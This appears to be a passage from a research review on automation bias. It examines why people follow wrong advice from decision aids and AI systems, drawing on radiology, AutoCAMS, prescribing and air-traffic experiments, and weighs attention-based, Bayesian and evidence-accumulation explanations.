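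When the radiologists saw a falsified recommendation before deciding, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). When they saw it after an initial reading, they changed a correct answer towards the wrong recommendation in 61 of 180 cases (33.9%).

These figures measure slightly different things. Some radiologists in the 65 cases might have chosen the wrong category without any advice, since neighbouring categories can be hard to tell apart. In the 61 cases, each radiologist had already reached the correct answer from the image, so failing to find the evidence is a poor explanation for their errors. If any of the other initial readings were wrong, the radiologists abandoned more than 33.9% of their correct answers. However, each falsified recommendation was plausible, and an expert who is unsure between two categories might sensibly give some weight to a second opinion.

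The heatmaps were more effective than the order of the advice. With them, the two error rates fell to 17.8% and 17.2%. AuntMinnieEurope reports no gaze measurements, so it is unclear whether the radiologists examined the image differently or trusted the AI less when the heatmap highlighted an irrelevant area. They may also have improved with practice if the session with heatmaps always came last. The benefit was smaller after adjustment: the odds of following advice seen first were 0.56 times the odds without heatmaps, compared with 0.38 times in the raw counts.

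Having people judge before they see the advice worked better in an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, which Agudo and colleagues describe. Participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal and replace it. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, people who answered before seeing it followed it less often and performed better than those who saw it first, although some still followed it.

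All these experiments asked people to commit to a conclusion. Asking them to write down the evidence would be a different test. In AutoCAMS, for example, half of the students could have to record the nitrogen flow beside the flow that the aid's diagnosis implied, while the others only opened the same gauges. This would show whether recording the values reduces errors when everyone has made a complete check. A written record would prevent forgetting and make some misreadings easier to catch, but it might not help someone who had noticed the contradiction and decided to trust the aid anyway.

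### Opening the evidence behind an AI's answer

AI advisers based on language models often provide sources that users can open. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people reviewed an AI system's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. Half of the verdicts were wrong. For each claim, participants saw the verdict (true or false), the AI's level of certainty, and two boxes they could click to read the documents behind the verdict. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

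Sixty-four percent of people opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. People still chose to use the wrong verdicts 35.7% of the time, compared with 73.4% for the correct ones.

In the same experiment, Warren and colleagues randomly gave some participants a written explanation of the AI's verdict or its uncertainty, and gave others no real explanation. Without an explanation, 83% of people opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations. Yet they used 35.5% of the wrong verdicts, which was between the other groups' rates of 32.1% and 39.5%. Opening more documents was therefore not associated with fewer errors. However, the explanations quoted or summarised parts of the documents, so people who opened fewer may still have seen as much of the important evidence.

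Warren and colleagues logged which documents people opened, but did not report in their main results how often those who opened both still accepted a wrong verdict. The figures for the group without explanations give a lower limit. Its 69 members each saw four wrong verdicts and accepted 98 of the 276. About 12 of them did not open every document. Even if those 12 accepted all 48 of their wrong verdicts, the other 57 would still have accepted 50 of their 228, or 22%.

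That figure may not be the risk after a complete check. The AI had based its wrong verdicts on the same two documents, so they may not always have contained enough information to expose the mistake. Time pressure may have contributed too, since people had five minutes for each claim. People also declined to use about a quarter of the correct verdicts, so choosing to do more research did not necessarily mean they had found an error.

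Listing sources can reduce errors even when people rarely open them. Warren and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when it listed its sources, though they clicked on a source only 22–28% of the time. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) attribute such results to sources making answers easier to verify. Because people clicked so rarely, easier verification can explain only part of the effect. Warren and colleagues suggest that the credibility of the listed sources may matter more than the information behind the links.

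Blanchard and colleagues reviewed research on AI systems that may give plausible but false answers, especially those that organisations such as companies and hospitals provide. They distinguish trying to verify an answer from successfully finding the error. All 18 studies in their table examine whether people relied on the AI, but only six examine verification. They do not report how often people opened the contradicting evidence and still accepted a wrong answer.

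In one of the six studies, Liu and colleagues recorded 77 people solving quizzes, summarising articles and planning trips with a language model that sometimes supplied planted misinformation. People who relied on it heavily tended to copy whole paragraphs and skip the initial reading, as one would expect if they were not checking. But they also sometimes hesitated over misinformation before accepting it. The hesitation suggests they had noticed something wrong, although it could also come from general uncertainty about the task.

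General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects in the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed. When Kıyak and colleagues warned medical students that "ChatGPT can make mistakes", the students followed its diagnostic advice about as much as students without the warning. Describing where an AI tends to fail looks more promising. Cabrera and colleagues gave people such descriptions in three kinds of task, which helped them detect the AI's errors and decide when to rely on it. People can learn from such a description, but not from a general warning, which answers to doubt and what to look for when checking them.

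## Do attention shifts cause automation bias or only accompany it?

Encouraging people to check has sometimes reduced their errors and sometimes made them check more without reducing their errors. The second result is hard to explain if people follow wrong advice because the automation has drawn their attention away from the data, as a popular account of automation bias holds. Lyell and colleagues wrote in 2017 that it was unclear which of the proposed causes of automation bias actually cause it, and pointed to people who err after viewing all the information they need. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives two possible reasons why people follow incorrect advice, which are that they overlook signs of an error or that they think the system's judgement is better than their own.

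According to the attention explanation, the aid reduces the attention people give to the raw data, and this reduction makes them more likely to follow wrong advice. An experiment can support one of these causal claims without supporting the other. For example, the radiologists who searched less of each mammogram with AI also became more accurate, so searching less did them no overall harm.

### What an error after a complete check rules out

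Suppose a student accepts a wrong diagnosis after opening only two of the three gauges needed to check it. Skipping the third gauge could be related to the error in several ways.

Eleven students in the first AutoCAMS experiment of 2012 opened every reading needed to check the diagnosis and still followed it when it was wrong. Reduced looking is therefore not a necessary cause of the error. If it were, nobody who opened all those readings would have made the error, so even one such student would be enough to refute the claim.

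Reduced looking is not a sufficient cause of automation bias. If it were, everyone who skipped a gauge would make the error. But when the medical students did not open the page that contradicted a false alert, they still resisted the alert in 17% of cases. Errors after a complete check don't bear on this question, because the people who made them skipped nothing.

Looking less at the data could instead be one of several causes, making the error more likely without guaranteeing it. Smoking causes lung cancer in this sense, although many smokers never get it and some people who never smoked do. Trust in the aid or poor knowledge of the system could also contribute, and might produce an error even after a complete check.

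Finally, reduced looking could accompany errors without causing them. The student may have accepted the diagnosis on reading it, then skipped the last gauge because there seemed to be nothing left to learn. In that case, opening the gauge would not have changed the decision. Or strong trust in the aid might cause both the reduced looking and the errors, by making people check less and dismiss what they do see.

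An error after a complete check refutes only the claim that people must leave a reading unopened to err. Reduced looking could still be necessary for the error, because a student can open every gauge but look at each one more briefly, or with less thought, than without the aid.

### The integrated model

The best-known attempt to build a theory on this possibility is in Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. Researchers had mostly treated complacency as a problem of monitoring and automation bias as a problem of decision-making. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that the two overlap and that attention plays a central part in both. Their model has four steps:

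1. A person has a certain *complacency potential*, a readiness to monitor the automation less carefully. It depends on the person, for instance on attitudes to technology, and on the system, for instance on how reliable it has been.
2. Depending on the situation, and especially on how many other tasks compete for attention, this readiness turns into an *attentional bias*. The person gives the raw data less attention than they need.
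3. The person loses *situation awareness*, an up-to-date understanding of what is happening in the system.
4. If the automation is right, nothing bad happens. If it gives wrong advice, the person may make a commission error, and if it fails to report a problem, an omission error.

Two feedback loops connect the outcome to the first step. When the automation is right, a careless check saves effort and does no harm, so the person becomes more inclined to check carelessly next time. When the automation fails and the person finds out, they become less inclined to do so.

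Manzey and colleagues tested both loops in their second experiment and found much stronger support for the one that starts with a failure. Students needed about 20 correct diagnoses to regain the trust they lost after one failure, and they kept checking more carefully even after their trust had recovered. Repeated success raised the trust of students who had seen no failure, but it did not reliably reduce their checking or increase their errors. Two hours may be too short for carelessness to develop.

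The second step keeps attention as the cause of errors made after a complete check. Attentional bias can mean that a person never opens a gauge, or opens it but hardly processes the reading. The student who clicked on the nitrogen flow meter and reported a standard flow would be a counterexample to a theory about overt attention, but this model treats the error as an example of reduced covert attention.

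Parasuraman and Manzey do not try to explain pure discounting, in which someone knows that the flow is low and follows the aid anyway. That person has the information, so the explanation based on lost awareness does not apply.

Their review also says that complacency arises when other tasks compete with the automated one for attention. This explanation is hard to extend to every commission error, because the students in the prescribing experiment had no second task to do while they prescribed. Lyell and colleagues made some patients more complex, with 17 pieces of information to consider instead of six. If a shortage of attention had caused the errors, students should have followed more false alerts for these patients. They followed 64%, compared with 69% for the simpler ones, and the difference could easily be due to chance. But people can also withhold attention when they have plenty to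 spare, so the result is stronger evidence against competition between tasks than against any role for attention.

### Is covert inattention a circular explanation?

Adding covert attention makes the model harder to refute, and a critic could say that it makes the explanation circular. Inattention is supposed to explain why the student accepted the diagnosis after opening a gauge that contradicted it. But the student's inattention is inferred from the error itself, on the grounds that an attentive student would have noticed the contradiction. If the error is the only evidence of inattention, no error of this kind could count against the explanation.

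The best reply is that the errors were not the only evidence of inattention. In the second experiment, Manzey and colleagues also asked the students what they had seen. If all five students who erred after checking everything had been able to report the contradicting readings, inattention would have been a poor explanation of their errors. One of the five could report them, which counts against the theory in that case.

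This reply is reasonable, but it covers only five errors. Nobody questioned the eleven students in the first experiment, and students in the second answered questions only after deciding, when they may have forgotten or misremembered what they had seen. So covert inattention can be tested, but the test so far does not distinguish it well from other explanations.

Excluding discounting also means that no error can contradict the model if researchers attribute every error with poor recall to attention and every error with good recall to something outside the model. The interesting question is then how many errors fall into each group. Manzey and colleagues attributed ten of the 11 errors in the second experiment to withdrawn attention. If the four students with poor recall had known the readings but misremembered them, withdrawn attention would explain only six.

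### Measuring attention without relying on the error

To avoid circular reasoning, researchers need a measure of attention that does not depend on whether the person erred, ideally one taken before the decision. The main candidates are performance on a secondary task, pupil size and brain responses.

A secondary task is a simple extra job, which people should do worse when the main task takes up more of their capacity. AutoCAMS has two such tasks, recording the carbon dioxide level on time and responding to an icon, so the Berlin researchers collected this kind of evidence from people with an automated adviser. In the first experiment of 2012, students whose aid carried out the repair got better at recording the carbon dioxide level on time as soon as they had the aid. Students with less capable aids improved more slowly, and students working by hand hardly improved. Response times to the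 icon did not reliably change.

This suggests that the most capable aid freed some attention, but it doesn't show that the attention came from checking, because the aid had also taken over the repair work. Manzey and colleagues also compared whole groups. Testing the theory would require knowing whether the students who later followed the wrong diagnosis were the ones whose performance on the extra tasks had improved most.

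Secondary-task results are also hard to interpret if researchers don't say in advance which result they expect. Solís-Marcos, Galvao-Carmona and Kircher (2017), in *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving*, used a listening task and recorded drivers' brain responses. They suspected that partial automation reduces attention within minutes because it gives drivers too little to do. If automation lowers people's attention overall, they may get worse at a secondary task, but if it moves their attention elsewhere, they should get better. Without a prior prediction, a researcher could count either result as a sign of withdrawn attention.

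The medical students' mental effort was lower only among those who made omission errors. This does not show whether attention shifts cause automation bias either, because effort over a whole task is weak evidence of what happened during the seconds spent on one page.

Pupils widen with mental effort, but studies of automation do not agree well enough to treat smaller pupils as a sign that someone has stopped processing the data. *Effects of automation trust in drivers' visual distraction during automation* found smaller pupils in drivers who trusted the automation highly than in those who trusted it little, which is consistent with that interpretation.

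*From Initial to Situational Automation Trust* found that pupils were about a third larger under full automation than under manual control. Light and stress also change pupil size. The most relevant result is from Causse and colleagues, summarised in the editorial *Trends in Neuroergonomics*. They found that pupil size in an air traffic control task was related to inattentional deafness, in which people miss an audible sound because their attention is elsewhere.

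Brain responses time-locked to fixations come closest to showing whether people processed what they looked at. Researchers record eye movements and electrical activity from the scalp, then examine the electrical signal from the moment the eye lands on something. *Using Fixation-Related Potentials for Inspecting Natural Interactions* explains that this links brain activity to the particular thing a person is looking at. If people who went on to follow the aid still showed a different brain response to a gauge that contradicted it than to one that agreed with it, they must have processed the reading to some extent.

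In *An Eye-Fixation Related Electroencephalography Technique for Predicting Situation Awareness*, Yang, Liang and colleagues developed a method of this kind for automated driving, where the drivers supervised a car but had no recommendation to judge. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* shows why it is useful to measure brain activity as well as fixations. Controllers made more fixations with a highly automated system than with one that adapted to their level of vigilance. Fixation counts alone would have suggested that they were more vigilant with the highly automated system, but their brain activity indicated that they were less so.

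Brain responses to single events are noisy, so researchers usually average over many of them, but a convincing test of automation bias gives each person only one or two surprising failures, too few to average. It may be easier to measure attention while the aid is still right. *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision* reports that brain activity related to monitoring declined as people spent longer supervising an automated system. If the people with the steepest decline were later the most likely to follow wrong advice after a complete check, this sign of inattention would have appeared before the error, so the error could not have caused it.

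### How many errors could complete checks prevent?

Even without a measure of covert attention, the existing counts limit how many errors incomplete checking can explain. If everyone had opened all the relevant data, and this had prevented every error that followed an incomplete check, it would have removed at most seven of the 18 errors in the first AutoCAMS experiment of 2012, six of the 11 in the second, and about 80% of those in the 2008 experiment in which most students followed the wrong diagnosis.

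These limits are generous, because some of the people who skipped a reading would probably have erred even if they had opened it. It is more realistic to assume that they would have erred as often as the people who opened everything. In the prescribing experiment, students followed the false alert in 46% of the cases where they opened the right page. At that rate, there would have been about 104 errors across all 227 cases instead of 147.

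| Experiment | Errors after an incomplete check | Reduction if the others had checked and erred at the same rate as those who did |
|---|---|---|
| AutoCAMS, 2012, first | 39% | At most 27% |
| AutoCAMS, 2012, second | 55% | At most 51% |
| AutoCAMS, 2008 | About 80% | At most 55% |
| Prescribing, false alerts | 65% | 29% |

The AutoCAMS figures in the last column are maximums because they use the lowest possible risk of error after a complete check. All the figures in that column may still be too high if the people who chose to check were also more careful readers.

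None of this sets a limit on the total effect of attention. Making people think harder about the readings they already open could prevent errors that opening more readings would not. The percentages also depend on how many people skip the check, so they could be much higher in a workplace where hardly anyone checks.

### Why comparing people who erred with people who did not is not enough

Manzey and colleagues cite a study by Schriver and colleagues in which expert pilots gave more attention to the cues relevant to a failure, and more attention to those cues was associated with more accurate decisions. The attention may have improved the decisions. Alternatively, pilots who understood the failure may have known both where to look and what to do, or pilots who had already spotted the problem may have kept looking at it. Any of these would produce the same correlation.

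Comparing the same people with and without an aid removes differences between careful and careless people, but it doesn't show whether attention shifts cause the errors. When the AI missed cancers in the 2026 mammography experiment, the readers' fixation rate fell slightly and they detected far fewer cancers, but the AI could have caused each change separately.

Randomly varying how much people look at the data, while keeping everything else the same, would help show whether attention shifts cause automation bias. The first AutoCAMS experiment of 2012 came close to this unintentionally by randomly assigning students to three versions of the aid. Students whose aid did the repair skipped more of the steps needed to check the hardest faults, yet they followed the wrong diagnosis about as often as the others. If skipping steps were a major cause, that group would probably have made more errors.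 But with 14 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, and the versions also differed in ways other than how much they made people look.

Instructions can also change more than attention. *The effects of automation-induced complacency on fault diagnosis and management performance* (Clegg, Vieane and colleagues, 2014) used instructions about engagement and accountability to vary how attentive people were. A person who feels accountable may look at more gauges, but may also trust the aid less or think harder about each reading.

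A cleaner experiment would give every student the same aid and the same instructions. For a random half, the necessary gauges would open automatically when the alarm sounded and stay open until the student decided. The researchers would compare the error rates of the two halves, including the students who would have checked everything anyway. If opening the gauges automatically reduced errors, leaving them closed must have contributed to those errors, although keeping the readings visible would also help students who forget them. A third group, whose gauges opened automatically but closed after ten seconds, would show how much of the benefit came from not having to remember the readings.

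If the automatic gauges made no difference, reduced looking would probably accompany automation bias without causing it, at least in this task. Covert attention could still matter. To test that, the researchers could give some students a demanding extra task only while the critical gauge was on the screen. All students would have the same reading available, so extra errors in that group would suggest that they failed to process it or hold it in memory.

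Such an experiment would have to be large. On the more realistic estimate, the first experiment of 2012 implies that complete checks would reduce errors from 43% to 31% at most. To have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction of that size, researchers would need about 275 students in each of two groups. The earlier experiment had 42 students with an aid, each of whom needed 4.5 hours of training.

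### Do wrong advice and missing advice cause errors in the same way?

In the integrated model, commission and omission errors result from the same attentional bias. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared the two directly. Participants managed a simulated environmental control system, some with a decision aid and some without. The aid worked perfectly for several trials, then without warning gave one group wrong advice and another group no advice.

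Wrong advice and missing advice both made people slower and less accurate and increased their workload. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more, while missing advice mainly slowed people down. Each failure was the first the participants had encountered, so the difference cannot be due to one group having learned to expect it, a problem Wickens and colleagues saw in earlier comparisons.

They interpret the result with wrong advice as a sign of automation bias and the result with missing advice as a sign of complacency. However, one mechanism could produce both. People might stop following the state of the system because the aid has been doing it for them. If the advice then disappeared, they would notice that they had no diagnosis and would need time to work one out. If the advice were wrong, they would already have a diagnosis, so nothing would force them to work out their own, and they would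 give the wrong answer.

Missing advice in this experiment also differs from the missing advice behind most omission errors. When a prescribing system fails to flag a dangerous medicine, the user sees no alert, just as they would after a safe prescription. But a person who expects a diagnosis and gets none can see that it is missing.

Earlier experiments offer some evidence for both views. In the flight simulation, students who felt that the computer had taken over responsibility tended to make more errors of both kinds, which suggests a shared cause. But if there is a single complacency potential, a failure of either kind should lower it and reduce both types of error. The AutoCAMS students instead learned to distrust only the function that had failed.

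Records of which readings people opened could narrow the possible explanations. If people given wrong advice opened fewer readings than people given no advice, they might have been less accurate because they stopped searching early. If they opened just as many and were still less accurate, the wrong advice must have affected how they processed or interpreted the readings.

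## Which other explanations fit errors made after a complete check?

Someone who has opened every necessary reading might still follow wrong advice through inattention. They might also understand the data but discount them, or misread them because the aid has led them to expect a certain result. Following an aid that is usually correct might also be a reasonable bet. Or the person might be overloaded, understand the system too poorly to notice the contradiction, or think less hard because the aid seems to share the responsibility. Different people may err for different reasons, but the explanations make different predictions about how long people inspect the data, what they can report afterwards and how confident they are.

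### Knowing what the data say and following the aid

A student who discounts a low nitrogen flow knows that it conflicts with the diagnosis, so they should report the flow correctly if asked at once and be less confident than after a check in which everything agreed. Inspection time is harder to predict because a conflict makes some people hesitate, but someone who trusts the aid enough could dismiss the reading immediately.

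The best evidence for discounting comes from the radiologists who gave up about a third of their correct readings after seeing falsified recommendations. In AutoCAMS, the only clear case is the student who reported all the contradicting readings and could not say why he had followed the aid.

Manzey and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) on pilots whose aircraft iced up in flight. One aid told the pilots whether the ice was on the wings or the tail, and another also recommended what to do. When the aids were wrong, pilots did worse than without any aid, mainly because they followed the advice even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The harm was greater when the aid recommended an action. Pilots feel the aircraft move without having to check anything, so a skipped check is a poor explanation for these errors. But pilots can feel a movement without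 working out what it implies, so they didn't necessarily discount the evidence either.

Four AutoCAMS students who erred could not report the contradiction. Discounting can explain their errors only if their memories changed after the decision. It also doesn't explain why anyone would trust the aid over a gauge. And we can't say that someone gave a reading too little weight unless we know how much weight it deserved.

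### Seeing the value that the aid led them to expect

The wrong diagnosis in AutoCAMS implied a standard nitrogen flow, so the students knew what to expect before they opened the gauge. That expectation could have made them misread a low value as standard, much as a proofreader reads the intended word instead of the misprint. Such a student would spend the usual time on the gauge because nothing would seem wrong, and would then confidently report the value the aid implied because the data appeared to support the decision. An inattentive student would be more likely to give a vague answer or a guess.

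The three students who reported a standard flow are the best evidence for misreading in AutoCAMS, though they could also have inferred that value from the diagnosis. Vicente and Matute found that people doing another task kept making a faulty AI's mistakes after it was switched off, which gives the misreading explanation some support.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for or interpret evidence in ways that support what one already believes. Manzey and colleagues thought it was an unlikely explanation of the AutoCAMS errors, again because the students had been trained and the readings unequivocally contradicted the diagnosis.

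These reasons give more cause to doubt biased interpretation than misreading. A student who knows that the flow is low can hardly interpret it as support for a diagnosis that requires a standard flow. But people can misread a clear display, just as they can overlook misprints, which are also unequivocal. Training could even make misreading more likely, because a well-trained student knows exactly which flow goes with each fault and so has a more definite expectation than a novice. Manzey and colleagues took the steady pace of the students who erred as a sign of inattention, but we would also expect a steady pace if those students had misread the display.

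If expectation distorts what people see, they should read the data more accurately before the advice appears. Kunar and Watson describe an experiment by Kunar in which people missed fewer cancers when the computer's marks appeared after they had examined the mammogram than when the marks were there from the start. That fits this explanation, but the early marks may instead have made people stop searching sooner. In the experiments with radiologists and with criminal cases, people followed wrong advice about as often in either order. Misreading can't explain the errors of people who had answered correctly before they saw the advice. It could still be important in AutoCAMS, where the automated diagnosis always came first.

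Researchers could also separate misreading from guesswork by asking students for the flow as soon as the gauge closed, allowing them to answer "don't know", and paying them only for correct values. Students who had misread the gauge would confidently give the value the aid implied, while many who had taken in nothing from the gauge would choose "don't know".

### When following the aid is the better bet

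A person who knows that an aid is nearly always right has good reason to doubt evidence that contradicts it. Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues point out in *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse* that always following an aid more accurate than oneself can be the best policy, even though researchers will count an error each time the aid is wrong.

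Bayes' rule shows how strong the contrary evidence has to be. If the aid is right 95% of the time, the odds are 19 to 1 in its favour before anyone looks at the data. Let *L* be how many times more likely the observed data are if the aid is wrong than if it is right. After looking, the chance that the aid is right is:

*P*(right) = 19 / (19 + *L*)

When *L* is 19, the aid has exactly a 50% chance of being right, so rejecting its advice is the better choice only when the data favour "wrong" by more than 19 to 1. The chance that the aid is right is about 66% at 10 to 1 and about 28% at 50 to 1.

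A clear gauge easily passes this test. Suppose a student misreads the nitrogen flow once in a hundred times. A low reading is then 99 times as likely if the aid is wrong as if it is right, and the chance that the aid is right falls to 16%. The student can click on the gauge again, and if misreadings are independent, a second low reading lowers that chance to about 0.2%. A reasonable student who noticed the low flow would therefore reject the diagnosis or take another look. Judging by their average inspection times, the students who followed the diagnosis did neither.

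An ambiguous image can lead to the opposite verdict. Suppose a faint shadow on a mammogram is three times as likely if the AI's rating is wrong as if it is right. If the AI is right 95% of the time, there is still an 86% chance that its rating is correct, so following it is a good bet even if this particular rating is wrong. But this depends on the AI's accuracy. In the experiment with falsified recommendations, the researchers had changed 30% of them, so the AI's advice was right about 70% of the time at most. At that accuracy, the same shadow would leave only a 44% chance that the AI was right. The radiologists didn't know about the changes, so their decisions could have been reasonable given what they believed and still have been poor bets.

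The calculation also assumes that wrongly following the aid is as harmful as wrongly rejecting it. If following bad advice is ten times as harmful, evidence of just over 1.9 to 1 is enough to justify rejecting it.

Someone who relies on the aid for these reasons should be able to report the contradicting data. Their confidence should be moderate and depend on how strong the data are, and they should take longer when a second look is easy. They should also follow wrong advice more often as the aid's record improves. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of another success after *s* successes in *n* trials as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Five correct diagnoses out of five give odds of 6 to 1 that the next is correct, and twenty out of twenty give 21 to 1. Practice with the aid would have raised both figures, but the students with the longer record still had more reason to trust it. Yet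 they made fewer errors, although the groups were too small to show a modest effect.

Reasonable reliance could also begin before the person reads anything. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes models of monitoring in which people process information according to its expected value and the effort needed to get it. If an aid is wrong once in twenty times, a careful reading will change the decision at most that often, so a quick glance may seem sufficient. This would produce short inspections and poor recall, just as inattention does. Reasonable reliance may therefore be a reason for inattention rather than a separate explanation. It is a weak justification for not reading carefully once an AutoCAMS student has clicked on the gauge, because the student has already made most of the effort.

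### Demanding more proof to contradict a warning than to obey it

If people weighed only probabilities, they would have as little reason to check an alarm that is right 90% of the time as one that is wrong 90% of the time. They could obey the first and ignore the second, and be wrong one time in ten in either case. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, therefore expected people to check both kinds rarely and about equally often, and to check most often when alarms were right half the time.

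Günzler and Manzey (2013), in *Asymmetries in Human Tolerance of Uncertainty in Interaction with Alarm Systems*, found a strong asymmetry in how people tolerate uncertainty. Participants did a monitoring task alongside other work, helped by cues from what the researchers neutrally called an "assistant system". The cues were correct 90% of the time for one group and 10% of the time for the other. Participants whose cues were usually correct accepted the remaining uncertainty. Those whose cues were usually wrong put a lot of effort into checking, although ignoring every cue would have carried the same 10% risk of error as following every cue in the other group.

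The pattern closely matched an earlier experiment with an alarm system and a riskier task. Günzler and Manzey concluded that people have a general bias towards complying, regardless of the risk or what the system is called. But in a later study, *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications* (2016), raising the risk made people re-check more with every alarm system, especially those prone to false alarms. So people do respond to the possible consequences, even if the consequences don't fully explain the asymmetry.

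Günzler and Manzey's result concerns only the decision to check, but the same demand for certainty could continue after a check. A student who sees a low flow might feel that one reading is enough to confirm a diagnosis but not enough to overrule it. That would explain why the student discounts the reading. It would differ from reasonable reliance because the student would hold a contradicting reading to a stricter standard than a confirming one.

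Part of the asymmetry may come from a preference for action rather than deference to machines. Obeying a warning usually means doing something, and the students in Skitka's written scenarios preferred acting whether the computer or the gauges indicated it. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by using an aid that sometimes recommends leaving the system alone. If people also demanded extra proof before contradicting that advice, a preference for action could not be the reason.

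### Too much to handle, or too little understanding

Contradicting data help only someone who can work out what they mean. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed research on automation bias and considered the role of verification complexity, which is roughly how much mental work it takes to check the advice. Many researchers had associated the bias with multitasking, but Lyell and Coiera also found it in single tasks, which typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring and advice that was hard to verify. They concluded that the bias seems to depend on how mentally demanding a decision is, whether or not there are other tasks.

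The review compares studies that differ in many ways, so it can suggest this link but not establish it. Few of the studies reported a statistical test of automation bias against a control group. The later prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues varied the load directly, and neither more complex patients nor interruptions increased the errors.

Workload affects how people use raw data in some settings. In four experiments by Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, people ignored many alarms when alarms were often false. They ignored far fewer when they had access to data that could confirm an alarm. This benefit depended on the workload from other tasks, but not on how much effort the check required. These results concern responses to alarms overall, so they don't show that busy people misunderstand the data they open.

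Overload and poor understanding predict different kinds of report. An overloaded person should be vague about many details, including those that agreed with the aid, and may rush or take a long time. Someone who doesn't understand the system can often repeat the critical value correctly but can't say what it means. For example, a pilot may read the mode label and still expect the aircraft to descend. Both kinds of people should usually feel unsure, although someone with a mistaken idea of the system may feel certain.

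Manzey and colleagues had good reason to doubt that poor understanding caused most of the AutoCAMS errors. The students had been trained, and in the final block of the first experiment they again had to diagnose faults without the aid. Those who had used an aid had improved at diagnosis about as much as those who had worked by hand throughout, so relying on it had not noticeably damaged their knowledge of the faults.

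The students working by hand give a rough estimate of how many errors poor understanding could explain. One of the 14 misdiagnosed the fault that the aid got wrong. At that rate, about three of the 42 students with an aid would have failed to understand it, but 18 followed the wrong diagnosis. With only 14 students working by hand, however, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as a third. For the reasons Manzey and colleagues give, then, poor understanding is unlikely to explain the errors of the group as a whole, but it could still explain those of particular students.

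Limited understanding may contribute more when people are unsure and use the advice to decide. Medical students shown a false alert and a page they found hard to interpret may have done this. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports a related effect in a task where people categorised shapes. People processed the shapes more efficiently with correct cues than with incorrect ones, and in the first experiment the benefit was larger when the task was difficult. It was less apparent in the second, where the kind of automated help changed unpredictably from trial to trial.

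### Leaving the thinking to the aid

People sometimes work less hard when others share responsibility for the result, which psychologists call social loafing. An automated aid might have the same effect as a human partner. Someone could then open every gauge out of habit or obedience but leave the judgement to the aid.

This explanation predicts quick or routine inspection and poor recall. It makes no firm prediction about confidence, because a person might feel sure that the aid has dealt with the problem or might not care much. Most distinctively, it predicts that people will examine the data more closely when they alone are accountable for the decision, even if the aid's accuracy is unchanged.

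The robot inspection study fits this account. So does the flight simulation, where errors were linked to the feeling that the computer had taken over responsibility. Making people responsible helped in a later flight experiment but had no reliable effect in the hiring task.

*Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in medicine, quotes an argument by Skitka and colleagues that automated cues make people less likely to seek other information or to process it in complex ways. People might save that effort because they have handed over responsibility or because the aid is usually right, so reduced effort alone is not evidence of shared responsibility.

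Several results fit poorly with the social explanation. Two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone, although each member could rely on a human partner as well as the computer. Having a second person to check might, however, have offset the loss of effort. In AutoCAMS, students whose aid carried out the whole repair had handed over the most work, but they followed the wrong diagnosis about as often as the others. Medical students who followed false alerts put no less mental effort into the task than those who didn't.

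### A head start for the advice, or a weaker case against it

Several explanations still fit the data on recall and inspection time. Another approach is to use evidence-accumulation models to infer how people decide from thousands of their answers and response times. In these models, each possible answer has a running total of evidence that grows as the person examines the display, and the person gives whichever answer reaches its threshold first.

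Advice could give the recommended answer a head start in this race, so that it needs less support from the data. Or it could slow how quickly people take in evidence for the other answer. Both can produce the same error, but usually at different speeds.

Suppose each answer needs 10 points to be chosen. The display adds 4 points a second for "the aid is wrong", which is correct, and 2 points a second for "the aid is right". Without influence from the advice, the correct answer is chosen after 2.5 seconds. If "the aid is right" starts with 6 points, it needs only 4 more and is chosen after 2 seconds. If neither answer has a head start but evidence for "the aid is wrong" grows at only 1.8 points a second, "the aid is right" is also chosen, but after 5 seconds.

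The two influences also affect response times differently when the person resists the advice. A head start of 4 points is too small to change the winner, and the correct answer still takes 2.5 seconds. But if the evidence for "wrong" grows at 3 points a second instead of 4, the correct answer takes 3.3 seconds. Slow correct rejections are therefore a sign of weaker uptake. Real models add random variation to the starting points and rates, and researchers estimate both from the whole spread of response times.

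Strickland and colleagues applied such a model to a simulated air traffic control task. Twenty-four people each made 2,400 decisions about whether two aircraft would pass too close to each other. For half of the decisions, they had an aid that was right 90% of the time. They had up to eight seconds for each decision, and the aircraft and the advice appeared on the screen together.

Participants were right 89% of the time without the aid. Correct advice raised this to 94%, and wrong advice reduced it to 73%. They took 2.48 seconds on average to correctly reject wrong advice, compared with 2.02 seconds for matched decisions without the aid. Participants who gained most from correct advice also tended to lose most from wrong advice.

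In the model, most of the effect came from slower uptake of evidence for the answer the aid had not recommended. The advice also added a little evidence directly to the recommended answer, but probably not enough to trigger a decision without information from the display. Strickland and colleagues tested a version in which the advice gave the recommended answer a head start, but the data did not support it.

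The participants' reliance was reasonable in that their accuracy across all decisions rose from 89% to about 92% with the aid. But the experimenters deducted nine points for following wrong advice and one for rejecting correct advice, and awarded only one for a correct answer. At the average accuracies, participants earned about 0.62 points per decision with the aid, and would have earned about 0.69 by ignoring it and judging as well as they did alone. They could not have calculated this, because they knew that following wrong advice would lose them many more points than rejecting correct advice, but not the exact penalties.

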